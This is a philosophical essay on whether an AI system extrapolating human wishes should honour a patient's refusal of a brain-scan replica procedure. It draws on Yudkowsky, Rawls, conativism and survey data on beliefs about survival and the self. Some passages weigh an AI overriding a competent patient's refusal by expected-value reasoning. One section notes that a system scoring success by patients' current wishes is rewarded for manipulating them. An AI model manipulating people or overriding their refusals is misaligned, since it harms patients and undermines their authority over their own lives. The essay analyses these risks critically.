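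He thinks a human being helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He argues that people are too unreliable at this kind of prediction and evolved too strong a tendency to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred himself protested. He allows that society makes exceptions, such as between parents and children.

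He then warns against applying the same rule to machines. Suppose someone gives Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous. Fred orders it to stop answering back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. He concludes that humans and genies need different precautions.

The genie example is a good argument against obeying every order, but Maria's case differs from Fred's in two ways. First, Fred does not understand what his wish will do, whereas Maria can foresee everything that anyone in the hospital will observe. Second, Maria is refusing something, so her system only has to leave a machine off, while the genie has to do something dangerous. The disease will probably kill her if the machine stays off, but medicine already treats refusals differently from requests. In many countries, a competent adult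 can refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and doctors must respect the refusal even if they think the religion is false.

A very capable AI might also lack the human weaknesses behind Yudkowsky's rule. It could predict Maria's later opinions better than any friend, and it need not have evolved a taste for meddling. But the interests of the people who build and pay for it could still influence its conclusions. A hospital that found scans cheaper than months of nursing would have a motive, much like the politician's, to conclude that its patients would want scans on reflection.

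Deferring to people's authority over their own lives gives the system less guidance when a patient has no view. A three-year-old has never thought about replicas, and her parents may disagree about them. An adult who arrived unconscious may never have said anything about them. In these cases, the system has nobody to defer to and needs some other rule.

### Imposing a disputed doctrine

The political philosopher John Rawls observed that free people who reason carefully still arrive at different religions and philosophies. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that a state should therefore justify its basic laws by reasons that people with any reasonable outlook could accept, without assuming that one outlook is true. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI lab DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), arguing that the task is to find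 fair principles for AI that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements, not to discover the true moral theory and build it in. One method he considers is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be.

Suppose people behind the veil have to choose a rule for Maria's hospital. Each might turn out to be Maria, who values her survival at 100 and a replica at 10, or the man in the next room, who values both at 100. Both patients have the same disease and a one-in-five chance of recovery with ordinary care.

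| Rule | Value to Maria, by her own lights | Value to the man, by his |
|---|---|---|
| Care for everyone | 20 | 20 |
| Scan everyone | 10 | 100 |
| Ask each patient | 20 | 100 |

Asking is at least as good for each of them as any other rule, so people behind the veil would choose it whatever their chances of being Maria.

Someone who would revise Maria's wish can object to treating her numbers in the table as correct. If she is wrong about replicas, the scan is really worth 100 to her, and asking her leaves her 80 worse off. A Rawlsian would answer that believers in souls can be just as confident that scanning is fatal, and that neither side should base the hospital's rules on a doctrine the other can reasonably reject.

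The strength of that answer depends on whether reductionism is more like a religion or more like the germ theory of disease. A hospital can require its surgeons to wash their hands without taking sides in a dispute between worldviews. But philosophers currently disagree about persons far more than doctors disagree about germs, so the Rawlsian has the stronger argument for now, though it would weaken if philosophers came to agree. The argument also doesn't make the hospital's policy neutral in its effects. If Parfit is right, the rule "ask each patient" lets people die because of a philosophical mistake, even though nobody has imposed the mistake on them.

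### Why a "no" needs fewer people

Maria's refusal is also a small part of what humankind wants, and CEV has to combine everyone's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky describes the quality of an extrapolation with three quantities, which he calls ad hoc:

- *Spread* is high when the extrapolation could come out in several ways, because the outcome is random or too hard to compute.
- *Muddle* measures self-contradiction. A man who would not want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but would complain if he did not, is muddled about bananas.
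- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it became obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

If Maria has heard the case for the scan and still rejects it, a wish for the scan lies at a medium distance at best. It may also have a wide spread. In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe a student, Freddie, who cares about her body's future after an eloquent lecture on physical continuity and signs up for teletransportation after an enthusiastic one on psychological continuity. If Maria is like Freddie, what she wanted after ten simulated years of philosophy would depend mainly on whose lectures she had attended.

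Maria's refusal need not be muddled. A muddled person would be dissatisfied with either outcome, but here each outcome would satisfy the person who exists afterward. If Maria recovered without being scanned, she would be glad to have avoided it, and if she were scanned, the woman who woke up would be glad of the scan. Someone who dreads the hospital's scanner but would happily commute by teletransporter could be muddled, though.

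Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated wishes that have little muddle or spread, with no strong disagreement. It rises as more people agree, feel more strongly, and become more settled in their philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, but by less if their opposition is muddled. He suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

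It should also be easier to counter coherence than to create it. Bringing about one specific future requires a lot of agreement because it rules out all the others, while preventing one specific future requires much less because it leaves nearly everything else open. Distance, muddle and spread therefore weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow, that is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

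Yudkowsky gives no formula, so the numbers in this example are invented. A proposal would have hospitals treat replicas as survivors and scan any patient whom care would probably fail to save. At a medium distance, 70% of people favour it, 20% oppose it and 10% don't mind. A group's weight is its percentage multiplied by the strength of its wish, the clarity of that wish (the opposite of muddle) and a discount for distance, which is heavier for a "yes".

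| | Share | Strength | Clarity | Distance discount | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 70 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Opposed | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 13 |

Weighting the votes by strength of feeling and clarity of thought cuts the supporters' lead from more than three to one to almost a tie. If a "yes" has to outweigh a "no" by two to one, the proposal fails. If the supporters felt as strongly and thought as clearly as the opponents, their weight would be about 28 and the proposal would pass.

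A rule against scanning anyone who objects would do much better. It rules out only a small share of possible futures. The opponents would support it, and presumably so would many people who want a scan themselves but would not force one on others. Together, these two results come close to deferring to Maria.

A low threshold for "no" protects a minority that wants to be left alone, but it also helps a minority that wants to stop other people from doing something. Some opponents may think replication is horrifying and want to stop the man in the next room too, so a low threshold does not guarantee deference to him.

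The bigger difficulty is that Yudkowsky demoted these rules later in the same essay. He realised that he had confused designing a starting procedure for finding out what humanity wants with designing a pleasant world for humanity to live in. He moved the rules about coherence and influence to the second task, as optional additions that might come out of the procedure later. He thought such additions make a starting procedure more complicated and more likely to be wrong, since they are only guesses. A procedure good enough to start with should be able to produce them without having them built in.

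He also worried that such rules are hard to remove. A high bar for approval applies even to proposals to lower the bar, and people who have to compromise about everything will find it almost impossible to stop compromising. So he wanted a sufficiently strong win to be enough to change the whole procedure. Otherwise, even if humankind became as sure that replicas are survivors as it now is that the Earth moves, the original rules might keep the hospital from acting on this for a very long time.

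Yudkowsky also did not want to build in a veto for individuals. When a questioner wanted people to have power over themselves but not over others, he replied that designing the system this way would already make the choice on humanity's behalf. He argued that people's combined wishes could later create individual rights, but a system built only on separate individual wishes could never change back to a collective one. He also thought a strictly individual system might fail infants and people with Alzheimer's disease, whose extrapolated wishes might not include being rescued.

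In the essay's final position, Maria's refusal is protected only as far as humankind's extrapolated wishes would protect it. He guesses that the procedure's successor would have a bill of rights. He also says that if people would not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them, the attempt should fail early and harmlessly. So humankind could stop the system on metaphysical grounds, but Maria alone might not be able to stop it from scanning her.

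### When attitudes settle who survives

We can defer to Maria while thinking that she is mistaken, but some philosophers would deny that she is. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller imagine two women, Martha and Phyllida, who agree on everything a teletransporter does and on the meaning of "survive", and who both believe there are no souls. Martha thinks she would survive the trip. Phyllida, who is attached to her body, thinks she would die. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find it hard to see what either woman could be mistaken about, since they now differ only in what they care about, though the usual explanation is that one of them has made a mistake about persons.

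Conativism, named after "conation", a term for desires and similar attitudes, reverses the usual order of explanation. On this view, the machine would kill Phyllida because of how she feels about a future without this body, whereas most people would say that she dreads the machine because it would kill her. The attitudes that matter most are anticipating a future person's experiences and taking a past person as one's origin. Conativists treat anticipation as a basic way of thinking, feeling and imagining, which different people direct along different continuities. They don't define it as expecting experiences that will be one's own, because that would make the account circular.

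The view is attractive partly because it makes survival always match what people care about, whereas Parfit thought the two could differ. Caring comes in degrees, so survival does too. If Maria half looks forward to waking up as the replica, the scan partly preserves her.

Johnston once held a related view. The philosopher Steven Luper explains in his *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death* that Johnston's 2010 book compares identity with colour. Just as people's responses to a surface help make it red, their identification with certain interests helps make those interests theirs. Different communities could have different patterns of self-concern, each able to withstand any amount of rational scrutiny. Johnston concluded that extremely good people, who care about everyone as much as themselves, literally live on in the rest of humankind.

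David Kovacs reaches a similar result through the word "I". *Self-made People* (Kovacs 2016) argues that people have some power to decide what they refer to by "I", and so which parts they have. *Diachronic Self-making* extends this to survival. Kovacs treats objects as spread out in time, as a road is in space, and assumes that any collection of these stretches of time makes up an object. When someone steps into a teletransporter, at least two candidates for being that person are present. Perisher ends in the machine, and Survivor includes both the person who went in and the person who comes out. The traveller's beliefs don't affect either object's history, but they decide which object "I" refers to, because the word refers to whichever fits those beliefs best. So someone who thinks the scan will kill them is Perisher and will die, while someone who expects to wake up is Survivor and will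 wake up.

Kovacs adds that people use "you" for whatever the person they are talking to calls "I". He imagines discovering that someone you have been talking to is the exoskeleton of an insect-sized alien, which controls it from inside. You should then start using "you" for the alien, but the alien has no duty to start calling the exoskeleton "I". On his account, a system that told Maria "you will wake up tomorrow, completely well" would be telling her something false, although it could truthfully say the same words to the man next door.

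### How wrong Maria could still be

On these accounts, people can still be wrong about their own survival. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller do not conclude that Freddie would become a dustbin if she somehow looked forward to being one. They count a relation as survival only if a rational person who knew the relevant facts could care about it in the right way. Nobody who understood dustbins could anticipate being one, because there is nothing it is like to be a dustbin. Kovacs excludes beliefs that rest on misleading empirical evidence or on a bad response to it. A paranoid man who thinks a scientist implanted his early memories, and infers that he is only twenty years old, is wrong about his age. But if a man knows his memories are normal and thinks, on philosophical grounds, that the early ones belonged to somebody else, then according to Kovacs he is right, and he began to exist twenty years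 ago.

Whether Maria could be wrong about the scan therefore depends on why she refuses it. If she thinks the scanner garbles memories, she has made an ordinary mistake and the system should correct it. If she refuses because she wants this body to go on living, she isn't mistaken, since both accounts imply that the scan would kill her.

Maria's belief in a soul is harder to classify. Martha and Phyllida have already agreed that there are no souls, so their example doesn't cover a woman who thinks there are. If Maria cares about her body's continuing, her concern still counts on Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's rule, because a fully informed person could share it. They mention an alternative rule that counts what she herself would care about if she were fully informed. The system would then have to extrapolate Maria to find out whether she would survive extrapolation, which is the problem it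 started with. Kovacs's account protects her better, since it allows beliefs that rest on philosophical reasoning and picks out whatever fits the largest consistent set of them.

Most believers in souls would not welcome this defence. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller present conativism as a kind of reductionism with attitudes added. If Maria thinks that a soul makes her who she is regardless of her attitudes, they would say she is right about the scan, but for the wrong reason.

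It also matters whose attitudes determine whether a person survives. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe a man who doesn't think he could survive into a permanent vegetative state and wants doctors to use his organs if he enters one. When this happens, his family visits and reads to him as they always did. According to the philosopher Marya Schechtman, social practices like these can be enough for the same person to be there still. At Maria's hospital, this view could support deferring to the community instead of to her. If doctors, courts and relatives all came to treat replicas as the patients they replaced, Maria might survive a scan that she expected to kill her. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reject this view because it separates a person's survival from what she herself cares about. They accept that a community can shape her attitudes, but hold that only her own attitudes count.

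### Saving people by persuading them

If attitudes determine survival, the system might be able to save Maria by changing hers. Suppose she refuses the scan in the morning, but after the system talks to her for several hours, she is looking forward to waking up in a healthy body, and it scans her at three o'clock.

*How to be a Conventional Person* (2004) defends a version of the view on which the conversation may well have saved her. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller compare persons with nations. A nation consists of land, people and certain practices, and changing the practices changes what the nation can survive. Persons likewise consist partly of practices, such as concern for their own future. Trenton Merricks had objected that nobody fears "death by paradigm shift". They reply that a person would cease to exist only if a great many practices disappeared, and that some of these may be hard-wired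 into the brain. This is a fair answer to the worry about dying, but it leaves open whether a change in practices could save someone. In unusual cases such as teletransportation, they say, ordinary practices leave people something to decide almost at will, which would mean that a successful advertising campaign for scanners could save as many lives as a new drug.

Their later paper makes this harder. Attitudes are not voluntary, so Maria can't choose to survive. More importantly, a person's attitudes at one time determine whether she survives from the standpoint of that time. Maria dies at three o'clock from the standpoint of the morning, but goes on living from the standpoint of the afternoon. So the conversation did not give the woman who refused the scan what she wanted, unless she was willing to let her later self decide, a possibility Braddon-Mitchell and Miller allow.

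Similarly, on Kovacs's account, "I" refers to Perisher in the morning and to Survivor in the afternoon. The conversation has changed what the word refers to without prolonging the life of whoever used it in the morning. When the woman wakes up and says that she used to think the scan would kill her, she makes a subtle mistake, because the morning's thought was about Perisher.

Johnston has since given up this approach. In *Surviving Death, Again* (2024), he objects that if later beliefs about the past can settle whether someone survived, the number of people in a body at one time may depend on what happens afterwards. Kovacs can answer that Perisher and Survivor exist whatever anyone later believes, and that beliefs only determine which of them a person is talking about. But then he has to accept that more than one person may be lying in Maria's bed and thinking her thoughts, and it is unclear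 what the system owes the others. Someone who spends a year on a dull task for a later reward may be sacrificing an overlapping thinker who will not be there to enjoy it. Kovacs argues in *Self-Making and Subpeople* (2022) that his view helps to solve such problems, but Johnston takes them as a reason to reject reductionism altogether. He now thinks that people are embodied wills, that the persistence of a will is a further fact, and that a will could have a different body. If he is right, Maria's attitudes don't determine whether she would wake up as the replica.

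Whichever account is correct, there is a practical danger that the system may manipulate Maria. Before the conversation, the best it can do for her is worth 20 by her own values. Afterwards, it can do something worth 100 by the values she then has. A system that scores its success by what patients currently want therefore gains 80 points by changing her mind, whether it uses a trick or a good argument. One precaution would be to score the outcome by the values she had before the conversation, but the system would then have no reason to act on a change of mind that she reached carefully and was glad of.

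### The empty box

The main objection to deference is that it may be like giving Fred the empty box because he asked for it. If the accounts of Braddon-Mitchell, Miller and Kovacs are wrong, and a replica is about as good as survival, then Maria has given up almost everything she had reason to want. Yudkowsky himself asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including changes that were plainly for the better, and Maria's horror of the scanner might be like theirs.

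The objection is stronger on the running figures. Let $p$ be the probability that a replica is as good for Maria as survival, and suppose that otherwise it is worth the 10 she gives it. The scan is then worth $10+90p$, and ordinary care is worth 20, so the scan is better whenever $p$ is above one in nine. A system could therefore calculate that it should override Maria even if she was very probably right. If care had an even chance of working, $p$ would have to be above four in nine, and if care worked nine times in ten, above eight in nine. For any given $p$, deferring loses more expected value when care is less likely to work.

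One could dispute the calculation, which assumes that 100 means the same on both theories and gives no weight to the harm of destroying a woman's body against her will. But a defender of deference probably shouldn't rely only on these objections. A doctor could do a similar calculation for the patient who refuses a transfusion, and would be far more likely to be right about blood than anyone is to be right about persons. The doctor would still have to respect the refusal, because the patient's authority doesn't come from her being likely to choose well.

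The best reply is that Maria's choice mainly affects Maria. Yudkowsky's examples from 1800 support her case. The people in them would have objected to the end of slavery and to interracial marriage, and overruling them freed others to live as they wished. Overruling Maria wouldn't free anyone, because she doesn't ask the hospital to keep anyone else out of the scanner.

Maria's choice mainly concerns her, but it also affects her children, who might well prefer a mother with all her memories to no mother at all. Patients who refuse transfusions often have children too. This is not usually enough reason to override their refusal, but the refusal can still harm people other than the patient.

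Reductionists have a further reason to doubt that the choice is purely Maria's own affair, though it applies less well to the scanner than to smoking. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that great imprudence can be morally wrong, because a person's distant future self may be so weakly connected to her that harming it is like harming somebody else. On this view, a boy who takes up smoking risks harming the man he will become, and other people have more reason to stop him than if he were risking only himself. This is a serious argument for paternalism about smoking, where the later self will exist and bear the harm. But if Maria refuses the scanner, the woman who would have woken up never exists, and few people think that failing to create someone wrongs her.

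## What people believe about survival, and whether belief changes self-concern

A hospital that deferred to its patients would want to know how many will answer as Maria does, which depends partly on how many people reject reductionism. A system that tried to predict what patients would want after more reflection would also need to establish whether people who accept reductionism come to care less about their own survival. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on both points, but they have almost never asked exactly the questions such a system would need answered.

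### What philosophers answered

In October and November 2020, 1,785 professional philosophers completed the PhilPapers Survey, which asked up to a hundred disputed questions. Three of the findings in *Survey Results* bear on Maria's case.

| Question | Number who answered | Answers they accepted or leaned towards |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | 1,615 | Psychological view 43.65%, biological view 19.07%, further-fact view 14.86%, other 31.58% |
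| Teletransporter (new matter) | 1,575 | Survival 35.24%, death 40.06%, other 25.52% |
| Mind uploading (a digital emulation replaces the brain) | 1,016 | Survival 27.46%, death 54.23%, other 18.80% |

Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the rows add up to more than 100%. Fewer people answered the uploading question because it was required for only about a sixth of respondents and optional for the rest.

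The psychological view is the most popular, but fewer than half of the respondents hold it, and about one in seven accepts a further fact. Adding the psychological and biological answers together would not give the share of reductionists, because respondents were asked which kind of fact persistence follows, not whether there is anything more to persistence than facts of that kind. Someone could hold the psychological view and also think there must always be a deep yes-or-no answer about whether a person has lasted. Someone else could think, as Skrzypek does, that we are animals whose identity depends on an immaterial soul.

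The survey's teletransporter question most resembles Maria's scanner, but both reductionists and believers in souls can give either answer to it. Parfit would have been hard to classify, because the survey has no option for people who think teletransportation is death but that this doesn't matter much.

Uploading also raises the question of whether a computer could be conscious. A philosopher who thinks that no emulation could feel anything will answer "death" without needing a theory of personal identity. The correlations between answers suggest that views about computer consciousness affected the result. A correlation of 1 would mean that two answers always went together, and 0 that they were unrelated. Saying that a person would survive uploading had a correlation of 0.36 with the psychological view, 0.36 with willingness to attribute consciousness to AI systems, and 0.65 with saying that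 a person would survive the teletransporter.

The respondents were also not representative of the world's philosophers. About 23% of those invited completed the survey, and about 80% of respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition. The organisers included no questions from non-Western traditions, although Buddhist philosophers have argued about the self for over two thousand years.

These figures don't directly give a probability for Maria. On the earlier formula, the scan is worth $10+90p$ to her, where $p$ is the probability that a replica is as good for her as survival. Setting $p$ at 0.35, the share of philosophers who think the traveller survives, would make the scan worth about 42, roughly twice as much as ordinary care. But the survey didn't ask whether a replica is as good as survival, and some of the 40% who answered "death" may agree with Parfit that it is. The share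 of philosophers who hold a view is also a poor guide to whether it is true unless philosophers tend to converge on the truth, which is disputed.

Philosophers also disagree about how much survival is worth. When the survey asked whether they would choose immortality, 45% of 1,113 respondents said yes and 41% said no. So even if everyone accepted the same theory of persistence, a system would still have different wishes to extrapolate.

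### Souls and afterlives

Belief in souls is much more common outside philosophy departments. According to Pew Research Center's *Religious and spiritual beliefs* (2025), 86% of American adults think humans have a soul or spirit in addition to a physical body.

*Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports how many adults in 35 countries believe in life after death. In the median country, 64% said there is definitely or probably life after death. The share ranged from 38% in Sweden to 85% in Indonesia, and was 70% in the United States. The belief doesn't seem to be disappearing with an older generation. In a few countries, adults under 35 were more likely to hold it than those over 50, while in the United States and Canada the oldest adults were slightly more likely to.

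The interviewers did not define "life after death", and people seem to have understood it in different ways. In India, 43% said there is life after death, but 48% believed in reincarnation, so some of them evidently don't count it as life after death. The American figures, which come from separate surveys, suggest that a fair number of people believe they have a soul without being confident that it will outlast them.

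Neither belief shows that a person rejects reductionism. A Christian could think that God will rebuild the dead from a perfect record and that this is enough for them to live again, in which case resurrection would work much like the scanner. Conversely, as Parfit suspected, an atheist who expects nothing after death may still feel that there must be a deep fact about whether she will be the one who wakes up tomorrow.

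The figure for belief in souls comes closest to directly measuring whether people reject reductionism, since most people who believe in a soul presumably think it has something to do with who they are. Based on that figure, most Americans probably reject reductionism, at least when a question prompts them to think about it. The afterlife figures make this plausible for many other countries too, but much less certain.

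### Williams's two stories

People's answers to a pollster about survival may have little to do with how they think about their own survival when something threatens it. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to study how people think about survival by telling them stories and asking who survives.

Many of the stories descend from a pair that Bernard Williams published in 1970. In one, A's memories and character go into B's body, and B's go into A's. Before the swap, A and B learn that one of the two bodies will be tortured afterwards, and each can say which he wants it to be. A has good reason to choose his old body for the torture, since the person who remembers being A will be in the other one. This story suggests that people go where their psychology goes. The other is the story of the surgeon and Napoleon's memories, in which most people would dread the pain, as if they stayed with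 the body. But the surgeon's patient is in much the same position as A would be if the torturer chose A's old body. Williams trusted the second reaction more. Other philosophers have concluded that such judgments depend on how the story is told and are therefore useless as evidence.

Early experiments seemed to support Williams's prediction that people would treat survival as depending on their psychology in some cases but not in others. Tierney, Howard and colleagues, in *How Many of Us are There?*, describe one in which participants heard that surgeons had put the brain of a man called Jack into a robot. They tended to say that the result was still Jack only if the brain had kept his memories. Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno asked people what a future person would need in order to be them, and over 70% mentioned something psychological, such as memory or personality. Over 80% then rejected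 the suggestion that the future person could be them without having any of their memories. But Nichols and Bruno also told participants to imagine an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality, followed by a series of painful injections. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that they would feel the pain.

Tierney and colleagues conclude that people have at least two ways of thinking about themselves, which they connect with two kinds of memory. Semantic memory stores facts, including facts about one's own character, and some patients who cannot recall any event from their lives can still describe their personalities. Episodic memory lets people relive events from their own point of view. A woman who remembers falling off a horse at twelve remembers it as something that happened to her, even if she now has little in common with the girl she was. Imagining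 the future seems to use some of the same mental processes, so people can easily picture themselves in pain without asking what their character will be like.

Latham and colleagues ran a fuller test in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*. Each of 733 participants read one of eight versions of a story. In half of the versions, surgeons moved the participant's brain into a new body. In the other half, they wiped the brain's memories and personality to stop an infection. The versions also varied in whether the procedure succeeded and whether the story included painful injections. If Williams's prediction was right, people who read about the transplant should have thought that they survived only if their memories did, and people who read about the wiping should have thought that they survived only if their body did.

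Contrary to this pattern, a majority in all eight versions judged that they survived (or would feel the pain, which the researchers counted as surviving). Failure made a difference in some versions. For example, significantly fewer people thought they survived when the transplant went wrong and there were no injections.

A second experiment, with 1,109 participants, tested several ways of weakening this reaction. In some stories, no stream of consciousness connected the patient before the operation with anyone afterwards. In others, whoever woke up had a different name, and in others the doctors were replaced with scientists who had no interest in whether the patient lived. Majorities still judged that the patient survived. Participants apparently did not need continuous consciousness to make this judgment, which is a problem for Weber's explanation that people dread the Amnesiac's torture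 because the victim stays conscious throughout.

Latham and colleagues found that people's judgments did not reverse between the two kinds of story, and they see no need to appeal to a cognitive bias. They suggest that people may believe in a "featureless soul" that can outlast both memories and body, or may have several concepts of survival, including one that almost any outcome satisfies.

Some participants may also have been answering an easier question. In ordinary English, a patient survives an operation if someone is alive in the bed afterwards, and "will you feel the pain?" already refers to that person as "you". In the transplant stories, the patient's own brain is still alive after its memories have gone, so anyone who thinks the patient is her brain should say that she survives. The researchers also had to exclude just over half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing questions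 about what the story said. Excluding them was sensible, but the number of failures shows how hard these stories are to follow.

The word "same" creates a similar problem in the earlier experiments. *One—But Not the Same* discusses an old example of a boy who grows up to be a general. We can doubt that the general is the "same person" as the boy, meaning that he has the same character, while still using "he" for both and so treating them as one individual. Participants who denied that a brain without Jack's memories was still Jack may only have meant that he had changed a great deal.

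In studies of duplication published in 2018, Sara Weaver and John Turri found that people consistently judged one person to be in two places at once. Parfit assumed that if surgeons divide a man's brain and two men wake up, he cannot be both of them, but perhaps many people would not accept that.

None of these participants was asked about a scanner that destroys the brain and builds a replica, so their answers don't show how many people would refuse it as Maria does. But the answers are evidence against the idea that most people really care about psychological continuity, even though they talk about souls. If the hospital gave Maria the drug that erases memories and she recovered, most participants would apparently disagree with Parfit and say that she was still there.

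### Monks who deny the self

Parfit wrote that he cared less about his own future after he became a reductionist, and many Buddhist philosophers have held that a similar belief removes the fear of death. They teach that there is no self that lasts from one moment to the next, only a changing collection of traits and mental events, and that people fear death because they imagine they have a lasting self.

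In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested whether belief changes self-concern by studying Tibetan monastics at two centres in India, whose training includes the doctrine of no-self. They compared the monastics with lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online, whom they divided into Christians and the nonreligious. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist ought to.

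The first questions, which 520 people answered, were about the self. Participants rated how connected they would be with themselves in a week, a year and five years, where 0 meant completely different and 100 exactly the same. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements about the self, for example that each person has an essential core that never changes. A checklist of thoughts that might make death less frightening included the thought that no self stays the same across time anyway.

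The researchers then had 1,585 people fill in the Fear of Personal Death scale, which has 31 items on what frightens people about dying in a year's time. Four of the items concern self-annihilation, including fear of "the loss and destruction of the self". In a final task, 1,181 Americans, Hindus and monastics imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a single dose of medicine that would give them another six months, or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, with the benefit to the stranger rising from a month or less to more than five years.

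| Group | Connected with future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Uses no-self to cope with death | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Keeps the medicine in all ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastic Tibetans | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | – |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
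| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | – | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | – |

The monastics denied the lasting self far more firmly than the other groups did. When they rated their connection with the people they would be in five years, all of them answered zero. Nichols and colleagues had predicted that the monastics would also fear death least and be the most willing to give up the medicine, but found the opposite. The monastics' fear of self-annihilation was 1.61 standard deviations higher than the other groups', a very large gap for a study of attitudes. In the medicine task, they were between 0.91 and 1.08 standard deviations more inclined to keep the dose for themselves. Nearly three-quarters of them would not give up six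 months of their own lives even to give a stranger more than five years.

On the whole 31-item fear scale, the monastics scored about the same as most other groups. Only their fear of self-annihilation was unusually high. This is strange because those items are about losing the self, which the monastics had just denied having.

Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese were much less inclined than Hindus or Americans to believe in a core self, but fear of self-annihilation did not differ significantly among these groups. If that fear depended closely on belief in a core self, it should have been lower among the lay Buddhists.

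Participants marked each item from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", and the researchers then reversed the numbers so that a higher score meant more fear. If the monastics read the scale backwards, their true average would be 2.26 instead of 5.74, almost exactly what the scholars gave for an ideal Buddhist. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, and the medicine task, which did not use the scale, also shows monastics strongly attached to their own lives. Still, the possibility is a good reason to repeat the study with a scale that runs the other way.

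### Why the doctrine might not reach the fear

Nichols and colleagues think a fluke is unlikely, because they sampled two distant monasteries and the results on fear and on the medicine agree. Weaker belief in an afterlife can't explain the results either, since the monastics believed in one at least as much as the other religious groups did.

The researchers consider two more charitable readings, which apply only to the medicine task. The monastics may have been more honest than everyone else about what they would do, or they may have thought that a monk's life would do more good than a stranger's. The second reading seems reasonable, and making the stranger a monk too would test it, but it would not explain the monastics' fear.

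The researchers favour the explanation that the monastics believe the doctrine in one way but not in another. They deny a lasting self when asked, and would object strongly to being told they didn't mean it. But like everyone else, they remember their past and imagine their future from the inside, which gives them a sense that they were there and will be there. Tibetan autobiographies by people with high spiritual attainments contain the same mixture. The yogi Milarepa describes finding his mother's bones and being overcome with grief, and he writes about it as something that happened to him.

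This would explain why the fear persists but not why it is so much stronger than other people's. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the doctrine may more easily dispel the idea of a self that passes from one life to the next, because no everyday memories support that idea. A Christian or a Hindu expects her soul to go on after death, but a monastic may believe in rebirth without feeling that he will be the one reborn, so death threatens the only self he has any real sense of. The proposal is ingenious, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results and did not test it.

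If it is right, losing a belief in souls could make a person more afraid of dying. Someone who would revise Maria's wish might expect her attachment to survival to weaken once she stopped believing in souls, but she might instead lose a source of comfort and keep the attachment. Parfit's Extreme Claim would imply that her remaining fear was unjustified, but she could still feel it.

The study did not assign people to monasteries at random, so a strong fear of death might have led some of them to become monks and nuns. Monastic life might also make people think about death more often, or admit more readily to fearing it. All the Buddhists came from one tradition, and the lay Buddhists did not do the medicine task, so it is hard to separate the effects of Buddhist belief from those of living in a monastery.

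The study's most important limit is that none of the participants were long-term meditators. Buddhist philosophers distinguish the belief in a self that people learn from religion or philosophy, which argument can remove, from an innate grasping at the self, which they think only prolonged meditation can remove. They would expect monastics who had studied the doctrine without meditating for years to go on fearing death, so the study does not contradict their view.

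### Graduates and gift cards

Comparing existing groups cannot show what happens when a person's beliefs change, so researchers have tried to change them. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) gave students one of two short passages about leaving college. Some read that the characteristics that make you who you are change radically around graduation. Others read that these characteristics are fixed by the end of adolescence and stay remarkably stable. As intended, students who read about radical change expected to have less in common with their future selves.

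Students who had read that graduation changes people also became less patient. According to Columbia Business School's account of the research, they were much more likely to choose a gift certificate worth $120 within a week over one worth up to $240 a year later.

Bartels and Urminsky found the same pattern among people who had not read the passages. They asked participants how connected they felt to their future selves. Three weeks later, they offered them gift cards, and those who had felt more connected were more willing to wait for a larger one. *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* had already reported that the more strongly people rated the connection between two parts of their lives, the less they discounted later benefits, including money and good days at work.

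If people care less about their future selves, they might care relatively more about others. *Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013) reports four studies in which people who expected to change more gave more away. Three involved real donations to charity, and one involved hypothetical choices about sharing with loved ones. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes participants dividing $155 between their future selves and someone they knew. When they felt closer to the other person than to their future selves, they gave that person $10 to $20 more than they kept.

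Tierney and colleagues used the same kind of passage to study punishment. They asked 182 people to imagine that a school had just discovered they had cheated in an exam. If the cheating had happened a year before, people who had read that the self changes a lot thought they deserved less punishment. The passage made no such difference if the cheating had happened only a week before, as one would expect, since few people think they change much in a week.

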